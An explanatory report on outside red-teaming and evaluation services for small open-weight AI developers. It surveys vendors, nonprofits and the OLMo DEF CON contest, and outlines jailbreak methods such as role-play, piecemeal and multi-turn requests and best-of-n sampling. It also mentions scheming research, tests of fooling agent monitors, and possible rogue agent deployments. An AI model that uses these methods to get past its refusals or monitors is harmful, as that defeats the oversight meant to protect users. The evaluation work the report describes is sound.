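# Third-party red-teaming and evaluation services for small AI developers

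## What is outside testing of an AI model, and why would a small open-model developer want it?

Outside testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not belong to the organization that built it. These "outside evaluators" may work for a security company, a nonprofit, a university or a government institute, and only some charge for their work. They send the model requests, measure what it can do, attack its protections or check its maker's claims, and then report what they found.

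Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, employ their own testers and still bring in outsiders. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI described three forms of outside testing at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024): a network of external testers who look for new risks, assessments by subject specialists such as national AI safety institutes, and independent research that the company supports. A small developer has no large, permanent safety-testing team, so an outsider may well do the only serious adversarial testing its model ever gets.

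Many small developers publish open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and change it. Most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline, though people often call them "open source" (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

### Six kinds of examination

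"Testing" and "red teaming" serve as loose names for at least six activities. An invented example helps to keep them apart. Suppose a six-person startup has trained Plover, a language model that helps programmers with their code. The startup has trained Plover to refuse requests for malicious software, and it plans to publish the weights in a month. (All the figures about Plover below are invented too.)

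Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its flaws. The startup gives a tester two weeks and a single goal of getting ransomware out of Plover. The tester tries role-play, asks for the program in harmless-looking pieces, switches languages, and keeps whatever works. The startup gets back a set of transcripts, each showing a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws broadly, as conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of a system. The number of transcripts means rather little, since a more inventive tester might have found more.

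A capability evaluation measures what Plover can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. The tester gives it 100 programs with known security holes and counts how many holes it finds. If Plover refuses to examine 60 of the programs, it will look weaker than it is. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes "helpful-only" versions, which have minimal safety training or filtering, among the things a company can give its evaluators.

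A safeguard test examines a model's refusals. The tester sends Plover 500 requests for malware, each using a known trick to get past the model's refusals, and has a person or another model judge which answers contain malware. If 40 do, the attack success rate is 40/500, or 8 percent. That figure depends on the tricks and the judge as well as on Plover, so comparing it with another tester's figure makes sense only if both testers have stated their methods.

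A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with fixed scoring, that testers give to many models. It can cover capabilities or safeguards, and its strength is that it makes models easy to compare. The startup learns, for example, that Plover refuses more malware requests than a rival of the same size. But testers can't use a benchmark to follow up on a suspicious answer. Longpre and colleagues similarly note that red teaming and other dynamic work, or failures in real use, reveal many high-impact risks.

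An audit focuses on requirements and claims rather than the model's answers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary standard for testing and certification, defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively against requirements specified beforehand. Say the startup has promised never to publish a model with an attack success rate above 10 percent. An auditor would read the test logs, ask who approved the last release, and check that the file about to go online is the one the tester examined. Brundage and colleagues warn that confirming a company's claims has limited value when the claims are trivial, and they want auditors to apply outside standards as well.

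Certification ends in a public statement that something meets stated requirements, often with a mark to display. The mark of UL, a product-testing organization, appears on 22 billion products a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Certifying Plover would be difficult because there is not yet a fully agreed standard to certify it against. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss independent verification organizations (IVOs), proposed bodies that would be officially designated to assess AI systems against set criteria. They note that American states and the federal government have yet to fully establish or align those criteria.

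### First, second and third parties

Common usage calls any outside tester a "third party". Stricter usage does not, and the difference matters to anyone who reads a test report.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) distinguishes between model developers (first parties), their contractors (second parties), and evaluators outside both groups (third parties). It lists three strengths of third-party evaluation: thousands of people are willing to do it, they come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. A vendor that the startup hires to test Plover counts as a second party because it lacks that independence, however honest and skilled it is.

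ISO/IEC defines the parties differently. Under its standard, a second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. An outside consultant who acts on behalf of the provider and under its control still performs first-party work. The standard defines independence as freedom from another organization's control or authority, and it warns against confusing its three parties with the parties to a contract. On a plain reading, a laboratory can be paid by the startup and remain a third party, as long as the startup does not control it.

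| Who tests Plover | Bommasani and colleagues | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| The startup's own engineers | First party | First party |
| A consultant who works under the startup's control | Second party | First party |
| A hired laboratory that the startup does not control | Second party | Third party |
| A bank that is thinking of using Plover | Not discussed | Second party |
| University researchers with no tie to the startup | Third party | Third party |

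A vendor could therefore advertise "third-party testing" in good faith under the ISO/IEC definition and still be a second party under the Californian one. The Californian definition is safer for someone deciding how far to trust a purchased report, because it takes into account that the vendor was paid.

### What the tester can see, and what exactly the result covers

A tester with black-box access can only send Plover prompts and read the answers. White-box access also lets the tester inspect the weights, watch the internal signals that a prompt sets off, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that prompts and answers are not enough, because many current evaluation techniques need the weights, the internal signals or the ability to fine-tune. *From Transparency to Accountability and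 Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and the same procedure still works after the developer changes the model's architecture. These positions are compatible, since the second paper treats black-box access only as a minimum.

Once a startup releases a model's weights, anyone can download them, so a tester who only sends prompts does less than any downloader could. Downloaders can, for example, alter the model. A tampering test imitates this by modifying the weights and measuring what the model then does. But having the weights is less than full white-box access as Brundage and colleagues use the term, which also includes access to the training data. The tester still depends on the startup for full access, and for any access before release.

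A bare model and a product built on it can also produce different test results. Suppose the startup runs a chat site for Plover. A system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message) restricts Plover to programming, and a separate filter blocks any answer that looks like malware. Attacks succeed 2 percent of the time on the site and 8 percent of the time against the bare weights. Both figures are correct because they apply to different systems under test. A system under test is the exact combination of model, settings, system prompt and filters to which a result applies.

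Kalkar and colleagues propose verification rules under which a finding holds only for the version, components and conditions on record, never for a developer or a model family in general, and an updated model needs a fresh review. The need for independent evaluation also depends on how the model is used. In their example, one model drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may call for independent evaluation. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the user accessed it before they can fix a flaw, but in practice most of the flaw-reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

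### The small developers, and two facts about open weights

Small developers come in several types, and they do not all need the same test.

A startup, such as Arcee AI in the United States, has customers to satisfy and may run a hosted product alongside the weights, which gives it two systems to test. University groups publish mainly for other researchers and may have nobody left to maintain a model once the project ends; Stanford's Alpaca, a 2023 adaptation of Meta's LLaMA, was a university project of this sort. Among nonprofits, the Allen Institute for AI has published training data and code along with the weights of its OLMo models, so an evaluator can examine more than the finished file. Then there are communities that fine-tune other people's models. Nous Research, which began as a volunteer collective, became known for Hermes, a series of models built in this way. Such a group inherits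 whatever flaws the original model had, and it cannot lean on the original developer's test results, because fine-tuning can wear down a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. (Z.AI, the Chinese company that helped to write the framework of Tse and colleagues, also publishes open weights but builds models with up to a trillion parameters, and is not a small developer in any useful sense.)

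All of them share two constraints that a company with a closed model escapes.

A developer can always open a closed model later, as Tse and colleagues observe, but cannot take back an open release. If the startup finds a serious flaw in Plover a week after publication, it can post a corrected version, but only users who choose to install it will get the correction. Copies of the old file will stay in circulation, and the startup cannot see who runs them or for what.

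The filter on Plover's chat site is separate software on the startup's own servers, which also handle usage monitoring and bans on abusive accounts. Someone who downloads Plover's weights gets none of these protections. The download does include the model's trained tendency to refuse, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

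How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to open models near the frontier, partly to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem, and an irrevocable release of a weak model may do very little harm. But they also argue that the largest open models would mostly be misused by well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning such models takes a lot of computing power and skill. An attacker needs much less of both to use a small model. A small developer therefore cannot assume that its model is harmless, and a capability evaluation is the direct way to find out.

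### Three things to want from a test

The most obvious benefit of outside testing is a list of flaws to fix. A model's builders tend to share assumptions about how people will use it, and outsiders have different ones. There is some evidence that this works. Brundage and colleagues cite testing by the British and American government AI institutes that found safety problems, which the developers then addressed before release. Those developers had engineers available to do the work, but a six-person startup gets the same benefit only if it leaves itself time and money to retrain the model after the findings arrive. That is a reason to red-team early and to get detailed transcripts.

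A developer may instead want evidence for a release decision. This requires testing the bare weights before publication and comparing the results with a threshold the developer wrote down in advance. The startup might decide to offer Plover only through its own site if the model finds more than 30 of the 100 security holes. Tse and colleagues want such caution to begin at lower capability levels for open models than for closed ones, because the protections of a hosted service largely disappear on release. Even a well-run test of the chat site, with its filter on, would be nearly useless for this decision.

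Finally, a developer may need a document to show to customers or regulators. Those readers want assurance, meaning justified confidence in a stated claim about the model, based on evidence that others can check. Brundage and colleagues expect audited developers to do better in procurement, to win the trust of hesitant corporate and government customers, and to have something to present in court. However, these predictions are about frontier companies with closed models, and the proposal does not address open-weight models.

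Small developers face little legal pressure so far. Among the laws Kalkar and colleagues survey, an Illinois statute requires yearly independent audits from 2028, but only of large frontier developers. California's SB 813 of September 2026 creates an official designation for IVOs but does not require developers to use one. Bommasani and colleagues note that Europe's AI Act exempts open models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk. For now, a customer is more likely than a regulator to ask for the document. Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing, or compliance with a sector's existing rules, is sometimes enough.

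One test can serve more than one of these purposes, but the purposes can conflict. Forty transcripts of Plover writing ransomware would be useful to its engineers but could discourage a bank from becoming a customer. A startup that mainly wants the bank's business therefore has an incentive to order a narrower test, and a testing vendor that wants repeat work has an incentive to agree.

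## Which companies sell red-teaming, and what do they deliver?

Most companies that sell AI red-teaming seek customers who use AI, such as a bank with a new chatbot, more than customers who train it. The startup behind Plover can still buy from many of them, but it needs to find out what each one would attack.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) distinguishes two quite different services that are both called red teaming. Security-oriented red teaming looks for vulnerabilities in the whole system around a language model, and content-based red teaming tries to get harmful, biased or unwanted answers from the model. The security kind covers ordinary web flaws, such as broken access control, as well as prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into the text that a model reads. Much of that work would not apply to Plover's bare weights, which have no login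 page or customer database. But the model can still produce ransomware, and content-based testing could show how easily someone can get it to do so.

### Five types of vendor

The easiest place to start is an automated attack platform, a program that sends a model large numbers of hostile prompts and grades the answers. Promptfoo is the obvious candidate because its software is open source. Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Foundation Models* explains how to test foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other people build products. The user chooses a target model, a ready-made set of risks and some attack methods, then runs the scan. The report lists the vulnerabilities with suggested fixes, and the user can also read every prompt and answer, with the reason the answer passed or failed. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the software can connect to models that run locally,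 so the startup could test Plover without handing the weights to anyone.

Promptfoo also includes ModelAudit, which scans the model file for hidden malicious code but doesn't test how Plover answers a request for malware. Some common file formats can run code when a user opens them, so the scan is a sensible check before any open release.

Mindgard, which grew out of research at Lancaster University, automates more of the attacker's planning. Its platform first probes a system to discover its instructions, tools and behavior, then uses what it finds to plan attacks. Enkrypt AI combines red teaming with guardrails (filters that block bad requests or answers) and help with regulatory compliance. Its owner, Anaconda, says it covers more than 300 categories of attack.

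Gray Swan sells an automated tool as well, but its distinctive asset is the Arena, a public site where people compete for prizes by breaking AI models. Gray Swan has said in one place that this network has more than 15,000 people and in another that it has more than 23,000. It hires the best performers for private engagements. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* also describes a service that compares checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, and a safety-training service for makers of open-weight models, which Gray Swan claims is harder for downloaders to remove. The company is still active and independent. Its *Latest News* reports a $40 million funding round and an Arena relaunch in October 2026.

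Security consultancies sell engineers' time. Trail of Bits examines the whole machine-learning pipeline, including software libraries, the origin of the training data and the graphics chips. It also measures models' offensive and defensive cyber abilities against experts, leading tools and novices who use AI. This capability evaluation is a good match for a coding model like Plover. The security company Check Point has a more conventional offer. Its *AI Security Red Teaming* promises findings, a risk analysis and recommendations to organizations that deploy chatbots, agents (AI systems that act through software tools) and other AI applications.

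Trust-and-safety firms began by helping websites find abusive material, and they employ people who know how abusers behave. Alice, formerly ActiveFence, had spent eight years cataloguing harmful online material when it raised $140 million in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*). Its researchers try to break models before release, and its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. A software engineer could probably tell whether Plover had written ransomware, but might well miss coded hate speech in a language they don't read.

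Crowdsourced programs invite many independent researchers to attack the same system. HackerOne and Bugcrowd built their businesses on bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. HackerOne also uses bounties to find jailbreaks (tricks that get past an AI model's refusals), prompt injection, and privacy and bias problems.

A few specialist evaluators work mainly on frontier models. Irregular measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Faculty, which began as a British data-science company, has red-teamed models for OpenAI. A six-person startup would probably be an unusual customer for any of them, and its small model might fail so many of their hardest tasks that the startup would learn little about easier kinds of misuse.

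### One engagement, from start to finish

Suppose the startup hires a vendor to test Plover before publication. The work has eight steps, and several require some adjustment to a standard commercial package for open weights.

The vendor and the customer first agree on what the vendor will attack, what counts as a failure and when the work ends. Gray Swan's *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* describes fitting each engagement to the customer's deployment. But the startup has to insist that the vendor test the file it will publish, without the system prompt and filter from its chat site.

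The vendor then writes a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Gray Swan's covers the model, its guardrails, its tools, its document retrieval systems and its user interfaces. Of these, Bare Plover has only the model. But an attacker could also download its weights and retrain them, which Gray Swan's list doesn't cover.

The startup next needs to arrange access for the vendor. Automated platforms generally need an endpoint, an address to which they can send prompts. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, for instance, accepts a model as a target if the model has an endpoint (*Get Started with Prisma AIRS AI Red Teaming*). The startup would therefore run Plover on a private server for the vendor. If that server adds the chat site's usual system prompt, the vendor will test the wrong system without knowing it.

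Software and human testers attack models in different ways. Promptfoo's sample settings for a foundation model include well-known jailbreak templates, combinations of several techniques, and "best-of-n", which tries many variations of one request. Gray Swan's human testers hold longer conversations and change tactics in response to the answers. For Plover, a tester might ask for a harmless backup program and, over ten messages, turn it into one that encrypts a victim's files.

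A person or a program must then score the answers. Promptfoo marks each one as a pass or a fail, and Gray Swan's testers also rate severity. The number of attempts allowed, like the choice of prompts and judge, can greatly change an attack success rate, as Promptfoo warns. For example, if each attempt has an independent 8 percent chance of success, an attacker who gets ten attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 percent. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but a reported success rate is hard to use without the number of attempts.

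The report should contain enough detail for the startup's engineers to repeat each attack. Gray Swan says it delivers an executive summary, reproducible transcripts, severity ratings, a prioritized repair plan and the raw data. The raw data is important because it lets the startup rescore the answers later with a different judge.

Fixing the flaws is mostly the developer's job, and commercial packages suit open-weight models least well at this stage. Vendors of enterprise platforms often sell guardrails as the remedy, but downloaded copies of Plover would run without them. The startup needs to change the model itself, usually by training it on the successful attacks, paired with better answers. Some vendors supply material for this, as Alice does for Cohere, but the startup still has to do the training and check that Plover has not become worse at programming.

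The last step is a retest, ideally with both the old attacks and some new ones, because a model can learn to refuse the exact prompts in a report and still comply with similar ones. Mindgard includes retesting in its workflow, and anyone with a saved Promptfoo scan can run it again. Gray Swan's description of a private engagement ends with guidance on repairs, and Check Point's ends with recommendations. A startup that hires either firm should ask for a contract that schedules a retest before the planned release.

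The firms' own descriptions suggest the following pattern, though a customer can often negotiate for more.

| Type of vendor | Usual target | Steps a buyer may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Automated platform | Any model or application with an endpoint | A threat model written for this developer; retraining |
| Security consultancy | Applications, software and pipelines | Retraining; a retest |
| Trust-and-safety firm | Models and applications, as separate services | Retraining, though the firm may supply data for it |
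| Crowdsourced program | Whatever the sponsor puts in scope | A count of failed attacks; retraining |
| Specialist evaluator | Frontier models | Retraining |

Crowdsourced programs pay researchers for attacks that work, so researchers have little reason to report the ones that don't. The sponsor gets a useful list of flaws but cannot calculate an attack success rate from it, because the total number of attempts is missing.

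### Bare models and finished products

An open-model developer mainly needs to establish whether a vendor will test the bare model. Promptfoo and Gray Swan explicitly offer this. Alice does too, but as a separate line of business. Its *AI Security Reference* distinguishes work for foundation-model laboratories from work on applications and agents. A startup that chose the wrong line could end up with *WonderBuild*, Alice's automated service for customer-facing products.

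Other firms focus more on finished products. Check Point lists organizations that deploy AI as its ideal customers. CrowdStrike's *AI Red Team Services* concentrates on applications and on how companies connect language models to their other systems. Mindgard can test open-source models, but its *See Beyond the Prompt* describes continuous testing of models, agents and applications already in use, for customers in fields such as finance and healthcare.

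Advice to buyers has the same slant. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison of 16 products, recommends checking that a tool can attack the buyer's real application and not just a bare model. That is good advice for a bank, but the startup needs a tool that can attack the bare model.

The startup could reasonably run Promptfoo on Plover first and fix whatever it finds, then pay human testers from a firm like Gray Swan or Alice to look for what the software missed. A consultancy like Trail of Bits could measure Plover's hacking ability separately. If the startup also wants to know how Plover behaves after someone retrains it, it should ask for a tampering test by name, because neither Gray Swan nor Check Point includes one in its standard deliverables.

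### Model developers that have bought these services

Of the known customers, Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators, is the closest to a small developer. Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) gives its size as about 50 employees. In an earlier version of the case study, published when Alice was still called ActiveFence, the company reported that its specialists had written hundreds of adversarial prompts across a series of exercises. The findings were used in retraining, and the work had to fit tight release deadlines.

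In *FLUX.2 [dev]*, the model card for an open-weight release, Black Forest Labs describes a testing process that other small developers could copy. Outside evaluators tried to make unfinished checkpoints produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who had not consented. They used text alone, then text with one uploaded picture, then text with several. The company used their feedback to train the model further before deciding on release.

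Black Forest Labs (2026) also reports that the FLUX.2 models showed less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities for serious risks as other leading open-weight image models in third-party evaluations. It credits its safety training with cutting vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 percent before release, which implies that someone retested the models after the training. Both results are relative. A 90 percent cut could take a model from 50 successful attacks in 100 to 5, or from 10 to 1, and a reader deciding whether to host the model would want to know which. The company adds that standard moderation can remove most or all of the remaining vulnerabilities in these two categories, but this applies only if the person running the model turns moderation on.

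Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and publishes the weights of some of them, is larger and has its own safety team. According to Alice's *Strengthening Model Safety with Advanced, Multilingual Red Teaming* (2026), that team lacked the time and resources to develop expertise on every kind of abuse in every language. Alice gives Cohere feeds of annotated risky prompts, which Cohere uses in training, and red-teams particular features and releases. Cohere's head of AI safety credits the arrangement with a 38 percent cut in "time to mitigation" within three months. The figure comes from a vendor's case study and measures how fast Cohere responds to problems, not how often attacks on its models succeed.

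IBM is a large developer, but its bounty program for Granite shows how much the scope of a test can matter. IBM offered up to $100,000 in bounties through HackerOne to researchers who could jailbreak Granite with guardrails on. The main guardrail was Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens requests and answers. IBM argued that finding attacks Guardian already stops is of little use, since it expects businesses to run the two together. That scope makes sense for IBM's customers, but because Granite is open-weight, someone who wants to misuse it can run it without Guardian.

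IBM publishes Guardian's weights, so a careful user can rebuild the combination that the researchers attacked. Plover's downloaders could not do the same with the filter on its chat site. IBM reports a jailbreak success rate of 0.03 percent on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, but this was also measured with Guardian running. IBM published the figure when it announced the bounty program, before the invited researchers had started, so it is not a result of their work.

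Customers that deploy AI can have more freedom than model developers to discuss their failures. Milliman, an actuarial consultancy, hired the testing company DeepKeep to attack an agent Milliman had built for its own use, then published a paper describing how the testers got around a well-meant guardrail. A model developer that did the same would be publishing instructions for attacking a product that people had already downloaded.

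### The buyers of the vendors

The vendor a startup picks today may have a new owner by the startup's next release. The security company Zscaler bought SPLX, a red-teaming platform, in November 2025, according to Agent Security Index. The software company Red Hat has bought Chatterbox Labs, a model-testing firm founded in 2011. Phoronix's *Red Hat Acquires Another AI Company* quotes Red Hat's plan to make the technology open source over time, which would help developers who could not have bought it.

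OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, announced on March 9, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), is the deal that matters most to small developers. OpenAI wanted the technology for Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep the software open source and keep supporting models from many providers. The first promise has held so far. Agent Security Index found an open-source license, a release from late October and new changes to the code on November 9, 2026.

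According to OpenAI's *Red teaming*, OpenAI offers the managed service only to enterprise customers with applications and agents to test, and points everyone else to the open-source tool. OpenAI also forbids customers to use the managed service on open-source or third-party code without its written permission. A group that fine-tunes someone else's model may want to ask whether this rule applies to it. Small developers can still use the open-source tool, but they have to run it themselves, and it now belongs to OpenAI, which sells competing models.

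Enkrypt AI's customers have seen less change. Anaconda, which distributes software for the Python programming language, announced in August that it had bought the company and that Enkrypt AI's existing products, plans and support would stay the same (Anaconda, 2026).

Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents. CrowdStrike, a large security company, announced in early November 2026 that it had agreed to buy the firm. The reported price was $95 million (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*). The deal has not closed, and it is too early to tell what will happen to Dreadnode. CrowdStrike plans to build the technology into Falcon, its security platform for businesses, and a model developer may then have to buy much more than a test to get it.

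The sale of Haize Labs looks like the clearest loss for small developers. Haize had worked on red teaming with frontier laboratories, sold an evaluation platform to large companies and run a free program for small businesses. Beacon, a Toronto holding company that owns 45 software firms, announced in September 2026 that it had bought Haize. Dina (2026) reported in *Beacon buys Haize Labs to stop its AI agents going wrong* that the team becomes Beacon's in-house research group and will work on AI for Beacon's companies. Small model developers that hoped for free help from Haize will probably have to turn to the nonprofits.

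## Which nonprofit evaluators will test a small developer's model?

Nonprofit evaluators have skilled testers but offer very few services that a small developer can simply order. METR, the best known, chooses models mainly by capability. SecureBio, which tests what models know about dangerous biology, has terms more open to small developers and shares one of its tests. In 2024, UL's Digital Safety Research Institute worked on a small developer's open model, OLMo, which hundreds of hackers spent two days attacking.

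### METR and autonomy

METR is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents and asks whether their makers could lose control of them. Its tests measure autonomy, meaning how much an agent can do on a computer without help. The tasks range from small code edits to AI research.

None of the 15 model evaluation reports listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers a small developer's model. The reports date from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and METR worked with the companies on those. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, large Chinese developers that publish open weights, and neither company was involved in the reports.

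The DeepSeek reports show that METR can test an open model without an invitation. For METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), it used a copy that another company was hosting. METR could do the same with Plover on the day of release, but it would need a reason to test a six-person startup's coding assistant, and it probably doesn't have one. The startup can't pay METR for an evaluation either, because METR takes no money from AI companies.

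The startup can still use some of METR's software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) announces the open-source release of Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud. But the startup would be testing its own model, and METR would not assess the results.

### SecureBio and biology

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. Many cover things that virologists learn more at the bench than from textbooks. One question begins with a scientist who is having trouble analyzing an influenza experiment. Scientists who had a doctorate in virology or were working toward one wrote the test.

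This test is much better suited to an open model that a university group has fine-tuned on biology papers than to a programming model like Plover. SecureBio gives the questions free to organizations with a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety, and it lists model developers among those who may request them. Export restrictions apply, and SecureBio may refuse a new group with no such record.

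SecureBio also assesses models itself. It asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost, declines funding in other cases, and rules out any payment that depends on the results. Its public reports state which configurations of the model it could use, and must say if its access was too limited for a sound judgment. These terms don't exclude small developers. In *2025 in Review*, SecureBio invites people who work on evaluation standards, mitigation tools or preparation for safety audits to get in touch.

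SecureBio's published work is nearly all about the leading models, though. In 2026 it tested two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the later version scored higher on the virology test than any model SecureBio had tested before. Its public dashboard tracks the scores of models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio does not appear to have published an assessment of a small developer's model.

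### Five bodies with other specialties

The nonprofit AI safety research lab FAR.AI leads a group of organizations, including SecureBio, that won a European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. SecureBio's three-year part of the work includes writing new tests and measuring how human experts do on them. The client is a regulator, so any benefit to a small developer would be indirect.

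Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for studying how models behave and what happens inside them. Open weights suit this kind of research, but the researchers would set the questions and timetable for a project on Plover, and the startup needs an answer before its release date.

Humane Intelligence became known as a nonprofit that organized public red-teaming events. The name now also belongs to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In their paper on verification bodies, Kalkar and colleagues list both this corporation and an Independent AI Evaluation Foundation among their affiliations. A developer that approaches "Humane Intelligence" should therefore ask which body would do the work. The paper argues that independent evaluation should serve ordinary companies that adopt AI as well as the frontier companies that build it. A startup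 that trains its own small model doesn't fit neatly into either group.

The Digital Safety Research Institute is part of UL Research Institutes, the nonprofit side of UL. UL Solutions, a separate company, does the commercial product testing. The next part of this section covers the institute's work on OLMo.

Thorn, a nonprofit that develops technology to fight the sexual abuse of children, is particularly relevant to developers of image models. In many countries it is a crime to create or possess abuse images, even for a tester with good intentions, so a developer can't simply try prompts and check the output. Only one of the 12 flaw-reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed told people how to handle such material. A developer of an open image model should take specialist and legal advice before any testing for this material begins.

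### Two days of attacks on OLMo

In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) let the public test OLMo, its open language model, at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part over two days. They filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

For a hacking contest with cash prizes, Ai2 and UL wrote a model card for OLMo, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately filled it with claims that no model could meet. To win money, a hacker had to show that OLMo did not behave as the card described, and a single nasty answer was not meant to be enough.

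Most hackers typed their prompts into a web page from the security startup Dreadnode. They then wrote a report arguing that the answers contradicted the card and submitted it through Bugcrowd's software to a panel from Ai2 and UL Research Institutes. The panel considered whether the flaw was important, supported by the evidence, and in conflict with the documentation. UL's institute had designed this process. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so hackers could not show the panel only the failures.

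The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because a hacker had found one prompt that produced something harmful and stopped there. A language model's answers vary, and everyone already knew that OLMo would sometimes fail, so the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. If the same disguise works on 60 out of 100 harmful requests, the developer has something to fix, which a single successful request for a phishing email doesn't show.

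Hackers are used to being paid for a single working exploit, and some were annoyed. The panel therefore introduced two prizes during the first day, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic flaw. The small prize kept people interested, but it also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks. By the end of the day, the panel had stopped paying the small prize for jailbreaks.

One security engineer first submitted single jailbreaks without success, then earned some $50 prizes until the new rule ended that income. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate general failures, and he finished with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues doubt that he would have continued without the early $50 prizes.

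Another participant, a policy researcher, ignored the jailbreaks and read the model card closely. The card implied that OLMo was suitable for every common use, including legal advice. OLMo gave legal advice readily, and some of it was wrong or invented. Ai2 changed the card during the event to rule out this use. Another Ai2 document had already ruled it out, but nobody had shown it to the participants.

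Ai2 also learned that its own setup did not work as expected. OLMo was running with WildGuard, a separate Ai2 model that detects harmful requests and answers. The panel had expected WildGuard to block these outright, but discovered while reading the reports that it only prompted OLMo to try again, with an added instruction to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants had no way of knowing about it.

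The organizers had also planned everything in three months and joined four pieces of software not built for the purpose. Hackers had no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, so they described them in free text. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. Some questions needed specialists, such as whether a chemical formula described something dangerous or illegal. The panel could consult legal experts on the spot, but a six-person startup could not. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports to a small scientific paper in need of peer review. They suggest that a developer that can't judge flaws in some use of its model should consider forbidding that use.

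The results are limited evidence of how OLMo behaves on its own, because most reports were about getting past WildGuard, which anyone who downloads the model can leave out. Participants also had little access to automated attack tools, including those that use a model's weights to search for prompts that work. The event was a useful test of the safeguards in OLMo and WildGuard together, but it did not test tampering with the model.

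Ai2 has since released OLMo 2, in November 2024, and OLMo 3, a year later. McGregor and colleagues expected the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the flaw reports, which included jailbreaks that Ai2 had not accounted for. They do not report how often those jailbreaks succeeded before and after any repair, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

Longpre and colleagues, including McGregor, have continued the experiment's work on flaw reporting with a system called FLARE-AI. It accepts reports about any AI system and can send one report to several developers and public registries at once. Someone who finds a flaw in Plover could use it even if the startup has never set up a reporting form.

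### Too few evaluators

OLMo got its two days because a conference, two institutes and several companies lent people to the project. Most small developers will compete for the time of very few professional evaluators. METR lists 27 people as technical staff and has published about four model evaluation reports a year. Even if it stopped evaluating frontier laboratories' models, it could evaluate only a small fraction of the open models released each year.

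Evaluators need skilled staff as well as money. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder calls hiring excellent researchers and engineers the central constraint on its work. The people METR wants could also work at frontier laboratories, where pay has been rising fast. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help with salaries. Training evaluators takes longer than raising money, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence called for an adequate supply of them at a 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described.

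The largest laboratories are asking for more of nonprofit evaluators' time. For METR's study of risks inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a researcher spent weeks working at Anthropic to test whether they could fool the software that monitors its agents. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators with access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues complain that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a few rich frontier companies, which largely decide what evaluators test and what they may publish. Evaluators embedded in these companies are also unavailable to small developers, such as a university group with an open model.

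There is a good argument for focusing scarce evaluators on the most capable models, where new dangerous abilities tend to appear first and the possible harm is greatest. METR concluded from its study of the four companies that their internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission), and nobody has a comparable worry about Plover.

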